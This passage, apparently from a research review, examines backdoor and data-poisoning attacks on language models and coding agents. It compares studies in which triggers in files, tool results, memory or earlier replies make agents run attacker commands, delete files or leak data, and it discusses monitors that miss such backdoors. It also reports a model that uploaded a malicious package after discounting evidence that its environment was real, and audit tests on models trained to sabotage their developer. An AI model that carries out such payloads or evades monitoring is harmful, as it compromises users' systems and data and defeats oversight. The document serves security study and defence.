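|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
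| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made every one of these backdoors stronger. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which the test presents the trigger, and the backdoor appears once fine-tuning teaches it that format. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but two of its three runs were below 5%. After fine-tuning, all three were above 87%. A tester who stopped after pretraining would have dismissed two backdoors that later worked on nearly every prompt.

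The one-attempt figures are much lower, because the earlier figures count a success if any of 32 attempts works. On average, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the attacker's command in about half of its responses to the file path, with a range of 37% to 62% across runs. For the rare string, the average was 1.8% and the range was 0.2% to 4.0%. A single exposure to the rare string is therefore unlikely to trigger the command, but an attacker who can show it to thousands of agents will still succeed on some.

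The clean agents and the neutral-identifier test are good controls for the rare string, but the evidence for the file path is incomplete. The researchers tested the path on requests to set up software or machines, which people often do by downloading and running a script. Clean agents never produced the attacker's command on these requests, so the poisoning must be responsible. But the paper gives no result for poisoned agents on the same requests without the path. Those agents may have learned to use the attacker's command for setup requests in general, with the path contributing only part of the effect.

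For the rare string, Hu and colleagues guarded against this possibility by excluding requests to download or install things from the test set, since such requests could act as a trigger on their own. Removing the paths from the setup requests and rerunning the test would take little work. The 92.7% is a sound measure of how often the payload appears on those requests, but until someone reruns the test, it is not a clean measure of a backdoor. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% also doesn't show that natural triggers are nine times as effective, because the two triggers were tested with different kinds of request.

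The file-path backdoor generalised beyond the exact paths in the poisoned data. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% on new ones, so a filter that blocks the known paths would do little to prevent the attack.

Ordinary performance gave no warning. The largest poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an agent without poison. They matched the complete reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. (There is often more than one correct command, so these figures understate what the agents can do.)

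#### Smaller amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, with one training run per setting. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of tasks. This amounts to about 22 of 32,000 responses, or 0.07%. The agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the string, so the backdoor was real but very weak.

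With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate in 32 attempts was 0.8%, lower than with 2,500. The researchers attribute this to noise from using a single run. Another result suggests the noise can be large. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%. In the main experiment, models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as much poison reached only 4.0% on average and 9.4% at most. The smaller amount of clean data may have helped the attack, or the run that reached 20.8% may have been unusually successful.

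None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents ever wrote the command. The harder payload, the post-training and the shorter documents may help explain why this result differs from that of the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much poisoned text as that study used.

Repeating the whole pipeline takes a lot of compute, mostly for pretraining. Pretraining the largest model took 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors, while all the later stages together took about 17 hours on eight or fewer. A researcher could therefore run many versions of post-training on one poisoned pretrained model to measure how much of the variation between runs comes from post-training, which three complete runs can't show.

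Hu and colleagues name their fixed payload as a limitation, along with their small models and the missing middle stage of training. They did not test whether a pretraining attack could plant something more flexible, such as a command adapted to the user's system or a subtle weakness written into whatever code the agent is editing. Their reinforcement learning used 200 tasks, each requiring a single command, so it is weak evidence about the much longer training that commercial agents go through.

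### When fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer starts from someone else's model without knowing it has a backdoor, then trains it further. They planted a backdoor in three open-weight coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when a particular comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

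| Model | ASR after planting | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning | Tasks solved by original model | Tasks solved after planting | Tasks solved by finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

In Zhan and colleagues' study, clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Their result probably differs from Hu and colleagues' because the backdoors were planted at different stages of training. Hu and colleagues poisoned a model that had not yet learned to be an assistant, so fine-tuning gave the backdoor a format to work in. Zhan and colleagues planted theirs by training the model in the agent's format, where the developer's examples could overwrite it. Neither study tested this explanation, and doing so would require planting the same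 backdoor at both stages in one model.

The results for the largest model should be read with caution, because planting the backdoor cut the share of tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the clean training never restored its ability. A developer who tried this model before building on it would probably have rejected it. A backdoor attack is usually defined as one that preserves normal behaviour, and by that definition this one had failed before the persistence test began. The two smaller models don't have this problem, because they solved no tasks originally and became more useful as training went on, but they remained poor agents.

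Zhan and colleagues also made a version of each backdoor designed to survive later training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this version's ASR was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points for the ordinary version. The finished agents solved the same share of tasks. The attacker had no access to the developer's training data, so the higher ASR didn't depend on knowing it. Tests of whether clean training removes backdoors, like tests of removal defences, should therefore include an attacker who expects the removal attempt.

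Reinforcement learning changed little in either version. The largest shifts came in a separate test with the trigger placed at the earliest possible point, where the ASR rose from 34% to 42% for the more persistent version on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6% to 12% for the ordinary version on the 30-billion-parameter model. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be chance. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* similarly describes a backdoor that survived extensive clean fine-tuning in agents that use tools or browse the web. Zhan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning in those experiments made the agents better at their tasks and left the ASR almost unchanged.

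A plausible reason for this pattern is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only what the model does during training. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model never shows the payload and so never receives a penalty for it. Fine-tuning doesn't penalise the payload either, but it trains the model to imitate text it didn't write, which may change its weights more. The evidence so far comes from short runs, and longer ones might weaken a backdoor that survived 150 steps.

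### What changes when the model can act

An agent reads its task, chooses an action such as opening a file, reads the result and chooses again. The software that runs this loop, called a harness, gives the model a list of its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. A backdoor in an agent can therefore go beyond the harmful text that one in a chatbot can produce, using the harness's permissions to delete files or send them to a stranger.

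The trigger doesn't have to come from the user. It can be in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, so an attacker who never talks to the agent can still activate the backdoor. Whether the attack does harm then depends on three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{agent reads trigger})\times P(\text{payload}\mid\text{trigger read})\times P(\text{intended effect}\mid\text{payload}).$$

Most studies measure only whether the agent's response contains the expected command. Hu and colleagues searched the agent's response for the command and never ran it. Zhan and colleagues gave the agent a partly completed task that already contained the trigger, and checked whether its next response contained the right command.

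*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of attack in *Kerkoporta*, a study that shares three authors with the post. They fine-tuned backdoors into two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before they act. The trigger was in text returned by a tool, and the three payloads were deleting the user's files, leaking every command the user types, and opening the machine to remote control.

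Syros and colleagues recorded how often the model attempted the payload, but counted an attack as successful only if the action took effect in the test environment. The two rates were equal in 11 of 12 conditions. In the other, the 4-billion-parameter model attempted the leak in 41.3% of trials but succeeded in 32.7%, because some of its commands were wrong. About 79% of its attempts therefore succeeded. A test that only searched for part of the command would have counted the failed attempts too, giving a rate of 41%. If the agent opened the file containing the trigger in only one task out of five, the chance of harm per task would be about 6.5%.

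#### Unfamiliar projects and different harnesses

The choice of test tasks affected the results more than whether attempts or effects were counted. In the same condition, the attack success rate was 92.2% on held-out tasks of the kind used in training but 32.7% in five real open-source projects. This gap closed at the higher of the two main poison rates, where success in the real projects was between 84% and 95% for all three payloads and both models.

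These poison rates are very high. Syros and colleagues report them as 25% and 50%, but those figures compare poisoned examples only with the original clean ones and leave out the extra clean examples they added. Poisoned examples make up about 17% and 25% of all the training data. At a stated rate of 10% or less, the attack never worked in the real projects, although it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. The attack suits someone who controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. These results are not evidence that a few poisoned examples in a large dataset would have the same effect.

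In 11 of the 12 conditions, the models never attempted the payload without the trigger. In the remaining condition, the false activation rate averaged 5% across five projects, but every false activation came from one project, where the rate was 25%. Someone who used the agent only on that project would soon have noticed. Testers should therefore report an agent's false activation rate for each environment as well as the average.

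The harness also matters. Syros and colleagues created the poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and then ran the same models in two other harnesses.

| Harness | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

They also report that an attacker can tie a backdoor to a single harness, so that it stays dormant in the others. An auditor who tests the model in the wrong harness would miss it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that a clean result in chat can't certify a model for use as an agent, because the trigger can be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns.

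A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning might catch this kind of backdoor. In the successful attacks, the reasoning mentioned the trigger and the payload, even when the final reply covered only the ordinary task. Models trained without this reasoning almost never showed the payload in the real projects (1.0% and 0.0%), though larger models may be able to learn the backdoor without it. The 9-billion-parameter model trained this way still had an ASR of 60.9% on familiar tasks, which is another reason to test on unfamiliar ones.

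Planting the backdoors lowered the models' scores on two coding benchmarks by 5 to 7 percentage points. Syros and colleagues attribute this loss to the attack, but they also cite work in which clean fine-tuning lowered similar models' scores by about 5 points. Most of the loss may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the poisoned data. A short round of reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on one benchmark to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%, while its attack success rate barely changed, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's attack success rate also barely changed.

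The result supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that training on good behaviour isn't an effective defence. The attacker ran this training, for at most 22 steps on at most 200 tasks, to repair the model without losing the backdoor. A developer would train for longer and on different data. Comparing the repaired model with the original is also unfair, since the original never received the extra training.

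### Triggers in earlier turns

In a conversation, the model reads its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so either can contain a backdoor trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used one ordinary word in the model's own reply as the trigger. The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to bring up the word. If the reply contains it, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn. A defence that checks only the user's messages misses the trigger.

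The paper reports success rates of 84% to 100% on four open-weight models, but these count only conversations in which the word appeared, which it did in 22% to 65% of first replies. On Gemma-7B at the lowest poison rate, the word appeared 22% of the time and the payload always followed, so the whole attack worked in 22% of conversations. Across all models and poison rates, the whole attack worked in 22% to 64% of conversations. An attacker with one try should expect this lower rate, unless they can restart the conversation until the word appears, in which case the reported 84% to 100% applies.

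In the controls, the same Gemma model refused 99% of harmful requests after an unrelated first turn, but only 83% after a first question meant to bring up the trigger word, even though the word had not appeared. The subject of the conversation seems to have become part of the trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues could see this only because they reported failed attempts to produce the word separately from unrelated conversations.

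### Tool sequences and stored memories

Some payloads need more than one action. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built agents that, when triggered, look up stored information about the user and then send it to an outside server in a request that looks like a search. The triggers are combinations of ordinary words from a field such as medicine or livestreaming. Zhang and Pei detected the payload by checking the agent's tool calls for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing request.

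This measure sensibly tracks what the agent does rather than how it describes its actions, but on its own it could count normal personalised searches as leaks. For example, a helpful assistant may look up where the user lives and then search the web for a nearby clinic. Testers should therefore check what the request contains and where it goes, and run the same test on a clean agent.

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of attacks on agents. It covers seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated car. But these attacks insert malicious content into the agent's plans, memory or tool results while it runs and leave the model's weights unchanged, so, like ELBA-Bench's prompt-only attacks, they aren't backdoors in the model.

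The attacks on agents based on GPT models succeeded on average 44% of the time through planning, 78% through memory and 60% through tools. These average success rates don't measure how many steps a trigger survives, although the paper's abstract calls them "trigger persistence". The averages also hide large differences between tasks. One planning attack on a Claude model succeeded 97% of the time when the model used websites and 1% when it wrote code.

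The benchmark shows why task scores are a poor warning sign. With one memory attack, a coding agent carried out the attacker's action in 88% of triggered runs but still completed 76% of its tasks, compared with 78% without an attack. Feng and colleagues also tried a check based on CleanGen, the runtime defence that looks for suspiciously likely tokens, and found only a weak signal. A weak signal is expected when the attack doesn't change the model, so the result doesn't show that CleanGen would fail on an agent with a trained-in backdoor.

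A poisoned memory and a poisoned model can produce exactly the same actions, but fixing one doesn't fix the other. A tester can often tell them apart by putting a trusted model into the same harness with the same memory and tools. If the payload still appears, something outside the original model's weights can cause it.

The table shows how differently these studies define success.

| Study | Where the trigger is | What counts as success |
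|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | User's request or attached text | Response contains the complete command |
| Zhan and colleagues | Code in the task or in a tool result | Next response contains the command |
| Syros and colleagues | Tool result | Action takes effect |
| Zhang and Pei | Words in the user's question | Memory lookup, then an outgoing request |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | Model's earlier reply | Harmful answer, if the trigger appeared |
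| Feng and colleagues | Plan, memory or tool result | Attacker's chosen behaviour |

### Stages and settings with little evidence

Researchers have now directly tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, at least once for each, but the evidence on compression is narrower. BackdoorLLM found that storing the weights at 4-bit precision barely changed the attack success rate, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues say that their multi-turn backdoor also survives this kind of compression. These tests compressed a model straight after the backdoor was planted, so they don't show what compression does to a backdoor whose success rate has already fallen from 100% to 7% after clean fine-tuning.

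Li and colleagues found that a malicious adapter could still work after a user merged it with a harmless one. Averaging the weights of a backdoored model with those of a clean one is a different operation and needs its own test. Distillation, where a developer trains a new model on a backdoored model's outputs, also needs its own test. The new model might not inherit the backdoor if those outputs never include a triggered example, but Clarke and colleagues' number lists show that apparently unrelated outputs can carry a backdoor. None of the three agent pipelines above includes either step, or the middle stage of training that Hu and colleagues leave as an open question.

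No study described here traces poison from pretraining to an action that takes effect in a realistic environment. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data but scored only a single response. Syros and colleagues carried out the agents' actions but planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. A study could fill this gap by running Hu and colleagues' finished agents in a sandbox on tasks with many steps, with the trigger in a file that the agent may or may not open. It would also show whether a backdoor that appears in half of single responses appears equally often after the agent has spent fifty steps on something else.

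## What prevents testing of the largest and deployed models

The largest agent that Hu and colleagues built has 4 billion parameters. The models most people use are much bigger, and many are closed. Getting direct evidence about them requires paying for enormous training runs or getting access from the developer. Even then, nobody can confirm that a released model is free of backdoors, and some of the most informative experiments are risky to publish.

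### The cost of a training run

A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a pretraining run from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C\approx 6ND.$$

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training works out how to adjust it. The largest model in the 250-document study therefore needed

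$$6\times(13\times10^{9})\times(260\times10^{9})\approx 2.0\times10^{22}\text{ operations}.$$

Souly and colleagues trained models of that size with three poison counts and three seeds, for a total of nine runs. The table converts operations to processor-hours using the speed Hu and colleagues achieved when they pretrained their largest model in 4.5 days on 16 processors. The last row is for the same hypothetical trillion-parameter model as before.

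| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, one large model | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 |
| Souly and colleagues, one large model | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 15,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, nine large models | 13 billion | 260 billion each | 1.8 × 10²³ | 130,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, all 72 models | 0.6 to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 180,000 |
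| *Gaperon*, one large model | 24 billion | At least 2 trillion | At least 2.9 × 10²³ | At least 210,000 |
| Invented frontier model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 86 million |

A cluster of 100,000 such processors would need 36 days to train the invented model once and most of a year to train it nine times. A mixture-of-experts model would take less time, because the rule counts only the parameters that each token uses. Researchers already limit repeat runs on much smaller models. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for their main poisoned models but only one for each clean baseline.

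A developer who is going to train a large model anyway could add harmless poison to that run at almost no extra cost, since 250 documents are a tiny part of the data. *Gaperon* did this with many more documents, but the whole project still took 15 months, seven researchers and three computing grants totalling more than a million processor-hours. It produced only one pretraining run at each size, so it can't show how much the strength of the backdoors varies with the random seed.

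Testing defences also takes a lot of computing time, even on small models. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of it for 2,798 experiments on image models, or about 88 minutes each. That total excludes two of the defences and any runs that exceeded the time limit. Many defences also need extra models for comparison, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Training them is manageable for an image classifier but hardly possible for a frontier language model.

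Sending a few thousand prompts to an existing model costs little, so cost mostly limits tests of training processes and defences, which need models with known backdoors.

### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can save compute by resuming training from a public checkpoint. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, starting from the midpoint of the original run and training for 100 to 300 more steps, which is at most about 0.2% of a full run. They could continue the original procedure exactly because Pythia's developers had also published the code and the internal state of the training algorithm.

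Such a short experiment can't show whether the backdoor would last until the end of pretraining. When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly from close to 100%. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. With one mixture, the ASR fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers declined to draw a general rule. A backdoor planted at the midpoint of Pythia's original run would have to survive another 71,000 steps, and the experiment covered only a small part of that.

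Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less compute. It can show how many examples that model needs to learn a backdoor, but it's a poor guide to the effects of poisoned pretraining data. In the agent experiments, later training on clean data strengthened backdoors from pretraining and weakened most of those that Zhan and colleagues planted by fine-tuning.

Adapters reduce the cost further, but they can be easier or harder to backdoor than fully fine-tuned models. Researchers who use them should therefore repeat at least one condition with full fine-tuning before applying their results to fully fine-tuned models.

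### Closed weights and closed data

Even a well-funded outsider couldn't test most commercial models, because developers rarely share the weights and training data. Abad and colleagues note that customers of a closed fine-tuning service can't control the training or inspect the resulting model. The provider also decides which models customers can tune and which settings they can change, and it can refuse a dataset. If a tester's backdoor doesn't appear, the tester can't easily tell whether the model was resistant or the service changed the data or the training.

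A tester who sees only a model's outputs can still answer part of each of the three questions from the start of this report. To find out whether a fine-tuning service can be backdoored, the tester can upload poisoned examples and measure the attack success rate of the resulting model. Uploading the same dataset without the poison produces a clean model as a control. To test pretraining this way, an outsider would have to put poisoned pages on the public web and wait for a developer to collect them, which would be an attack on everyone who trains on that text. The tester also wouldn't know whether the pages had passed the developer's filters.

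Access to outputs is enough to test a runtime defence that reads only the model's input and output text. The tester can plant a known backdoor through the fine-tuning service and see whether the defence catches it. Removal defences and most detectors require access to the weights.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can sometimes show that the model responds to a trigger, but only after guessing the trigger or learning it from someone. Even then, the auditor has no clean version of the model for comparison, so a planted backdoor may look the same as a jailbreak that would work on any similar model. Trying the trigger on other models helps a little, because if it works on several unrelated ones, it is more likely to be a jailbreak.

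Some governments have better access than the public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. For open-weight models, the main barrier is missing training data. *Gaperon* is an exception because its developers published the datasets, training code and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find when a backdoor first appeared, and can search the data for the documents that caused it.

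### No confirmed clean models

To score a backdoor detector, researchers need to know which models have backdoors. They know that a model has one if they planted it, but they can't be equally sure that a released model has none. When they use downloaded models as clean examples, they assume that nobody poisoned those models. If the detector flags one, they count it as a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real backdoor.

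*Gaperon* partly solves this problem. It's a good positive control because its backdoors and their effects are publicly known. But its developers trained it on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, so they can't certify that it contains no other backdoors.

Models can also behave differently under particular conditions even if no attacker has tampered with them. Microsoft notes that benign failures in building a model can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Developers also plant harmless triggers, such as a secret phrase that lets them recognise copies of their model. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these "fingerprints". If a scanner did recover one of these triggers, the auditor would still have to work out who planted it and why.

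An incident from 2026 shows how hard it can be to explain conditional behaviour in a real model. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic, its developer, concluded that the model had discounted evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

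Anthropic then examined the model's training and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its production models over time, and it hypothesizes that newer training environments are responsible. Nothing in the published findings points to an attacker, and the gradual decline fits a side effect of ordinary training better than a planted backdoor, since an attacker's trigger would be unlikely to affect a series of models and then slowly fade.

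The incident shows that a released model can misbehave seriously in conditions that its developer's audits missed, but not which part of the training was responsible. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without the suspected data and put it in the same situation, which would mean paying for another full training run. Anthropic instead tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated environments. It also said that building evaluations that predict real-world behaviour is difficult in general. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing its increased uncertainty after such incidents.

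### Publishing attacks and studying harmless ones

Publishing a backdoor experiment in full can help attackers as well as defenders, and researchers handle this risk differently. Hu and colleagues published the code for an attack that makes an agent run a stranger's script, although all the file paths in their experiments are invented. Lasnier and colleagues printed training examples from *Gaperon* but replaced the triggers with placeholders.

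About 80% of the defence papers in Abad and colleagues' survey released their code. Researchers hold code back for many reasons, so the remaining 20% doesn't show how many did so out of caution. Abad and colleagues, for example, planned to share their own code only after their paper was accepted.

The strongest reason to publish is that other people can check the work. The copied results in ELBA-Bench and the mismatched table in BackdoorLLM show how easily errors get into this literature, and readers who have only the paper can't find them by rerunning the attack. Researchers also need backdoored models to test detectors on. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that Anthropic considered the risk of inspiring attackers but decided that disclosing the result would help the field overall. The case for disclosure is stronger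 for poisoning attacks because attackers have to place their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

A released model with a harmful backdoor can end up in someone's product. People copy, merge and retrain public models, and the copies may not include the warning on the original page. A complete set of poisoned documents also saves an attacker the work of designing them, unlike a general finding about how many are needed. It therefore seems reasonable to publish findings and scoring code by default and to be more careful with harmful training data and models. TrojAI used another compromise for detectors, testing them on models that the competing teams could not download.

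Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying a harmless payload. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used *Gaperon*, whose backdoor changes the output language, instead of planting a harmful backdoor themselves. They explain that training on a harmful payload can also make a model behave worse when the trigger is absent, and that they considered it counterproductive to use extra compute to plant a backdoor in a model that others would build on. The language change also gave them a continuous measure, the difference between the scores the model gives to French and English words.

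Their study shows how much outsiders can learn from a public model with a known trigger. The French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model is three words long and worked 98.9% of the time in its original order. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time, which a tester who assumed that only the exact phrase mattered would have missed.

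Kulumba and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activations. After the trigger, the classifiers detected almost no French through much of the second half of the network, until the last layer. Yet disrupting the activations at the prompt's last position, at any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal must have been passing through those layers. A monitor that checked the activations for early signs of French would therefore have missed this backdoor. Disrupting that position also damaged the model's ordinary abilities, so it isn't a usable defence.

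The researchers suggest that other triggers may use similar mechanisms, because any backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry a signal through the network and change the output. That is plausible, but they could not get consistent results even for the German trigger in the same model, probably because the model's training data contained little German. Harmful payloads may differ more, because safety training directly discourages obeying harmful requests but not switching languages. A harmless backdoor that survives safety training is therefore weak evidence that a harmful one would.

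*Gaperon* is also an imperfect stand-in for commercial models. Its main versions score below most leading models of similar size on standard benchmarks, and its largest has only 24 billion parameters.

### What laboratories and governments disclose

In its 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it expects backdoors planted by deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" and knows of no way to rule out misbehaviour in situations it has not tested. It also says that poisoning could make a new model behave very differently from its predecessor and that its safeguards can't definitively exclude this. The report's overall estimate of very low risk leaves out threats in which deliberate human harm plays a central role, so it does not cover the risk from backdoors.

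Anthropic tested its audit methods on models with planted misbehaviour. In one exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to be subtly misaligned and worked hard to hide the problem, but human investigators found it. In another, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had produced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 with hidden instructions instead of training. A person working with an automated auditor later identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign versions.

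These exercises have a known answer, which outside tests of commercial models lack, but they are still weak evidence about backdoors. The three saboteur models had no training in concealment, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The exercises included only two benign models, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic separately tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could plan to misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but it had no confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

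Outsiders can't check the whole assessment, because Anthropic removed some passages that could help people misuse the model or that contained commercial secrets. Its employees can read the full text, and the company said some external reviewers would also be able to. In its April 2026 risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it tested simulated attacks on one key component of its system for monitoring training data, rather than on the full system.

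The main public work on backdoors in Britain is the 250-document study, which UK AISI carried out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. UK AISI calls it the largest study of backdoor poisoning to date. The researchers trained the models for the experiment and, as Anthropic notes, chose simple, low-stakes backdoors. UK AISI lists its alignment tests of released Claude models as a separate project.

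In June 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the risks that data poisoning poses to AI systems developed in the UK. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister Kanishka Narayan replied by pointing to UK AISI's "large study on backdoor data poisoning". The study is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but it did not test whether any system in use contains a backdoor.

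CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reported on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning, but good scores on such capability tests can't rule out a backdoor. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced findings on the performance, cost, security and adoption of DeepSeek's models.

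According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines instead of through the company's service, so access to weights was not the obstacle in that evaluation. NIST also ran the hidden-model tests for TrojAI, so it has experience with backdoor detectors and could run them on the weights of these widely used models. Evaluators couldn't calculate a detection rate from the results, because nobody knows which of the models are clean, but they could try any trigger the detectors recovered on new prompts.

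## Designing and reporting a study

Researchers who plant their own backdoors know which of their models have one, but they make many choices that affect the results. They should write these choices down before running anything, because a choice made after seeing the results can easily favour the answer they hoped for.

A sensible order for a study is to choose the question, define what the attacker and defender can access, choose the attacks and then the models, set the controls, set the metrics and thresholds, run the tests, and report both failures and successes.

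### From the question to the report

The question researchers choose to test limits what they can conclude. If they test whether a new defence removes backdoors from open-weight language models, even a perfect result wouldn't show that a downloaded model is clean, or how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

Researchers next specify what the attacker and defender can access. In this example, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. The defender has the weights and 500 clean examples but doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and has no clean version of the model. That last condition is easy to overlook, but *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender who had a clean model for the task could simply use it.

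The researchers choose five attacks that differ in kind, all of which make the model put news articles in the wrong category:

- a rare word as the trigger, with false labels
- a common phrase, with correct labels
- a writing style, with false labels
- a trigger hidden in the token vectors
- an adaptive attack designed against the new defence

The adaptive attack can't be used to rank the defences, because it targets only one of them. A fair ranking would need a separate adaptive attack for each defence.

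Each attack also has to work without a defence before it can be used to test one. On a dataset of handwritten digits, two of the five attacks that Abad and colleagues ran had an attack success rate (ASR) below 6% with no defence, so a low ASR after a defence would not have shown that the defence worked. Researchers can set a minimum attack strength in advance, such as an interaction of 20 percentage points, and report any attack that falls below it. A much higher minimum would exclude weak backdoors, which are harder for some detectors to catch.

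The researchers then choose three models of similar size from different families, because three would be too few to separate the effects of size and family if both varied. A study of detectors should also vary the training settings, since Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

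Researchers should record the exact version and numerical precision of each model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. One pitfall is to name a model without its version or precision, either of which can change how well it resists jailbreaks. Another is to assume that a result for one model holds for untested models.

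For controls, the researchers fine-tune a clean version of each model with each seed, using the same data without the poison. They test these clean models with all five triggers and test every backdoored model without a defence. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which trains models to resist backdoors in their reasoning, shows why the undefended test matters. A backdoored GPT-OSS model had a clean accuracy of 74.4% on school maths problems before the defence and 72.8% after it, so the defence reduced accuracy only slightly. Had researchers compared the defended model only with the original model, they could have attributed damage from the attack to the defence.

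A single combined score is convenient but can hide whether a defence left some of the attack in place or damaged the model. TrojAI's "fidelity" score multiplies the relative drop in attack success rate (ASR) by the share of ordinary performance that remains. A defence that halves the ASR without reducing ordinary performance scores 0.5, and so does one that eliminates the attack but halves ordinary performance. Fidelity also can't be used to score a clean model, which has no attack to remove. Researchers could instead require an ASR below 10% and a loss of clean accuracy of at most 2 percentage points, and report both figures. They should also report how often the model answers triggered inputs correctly after the defence, since a defence can replace the attacker's label with another wrong one.

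Practical problems may force changes to even a good plan. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations and ran 167. It lists the changes and the reasons for them, including limits on how fast the researchers could query a model, so readers can see that the gaps came from practical problems rather than unwelcome results.

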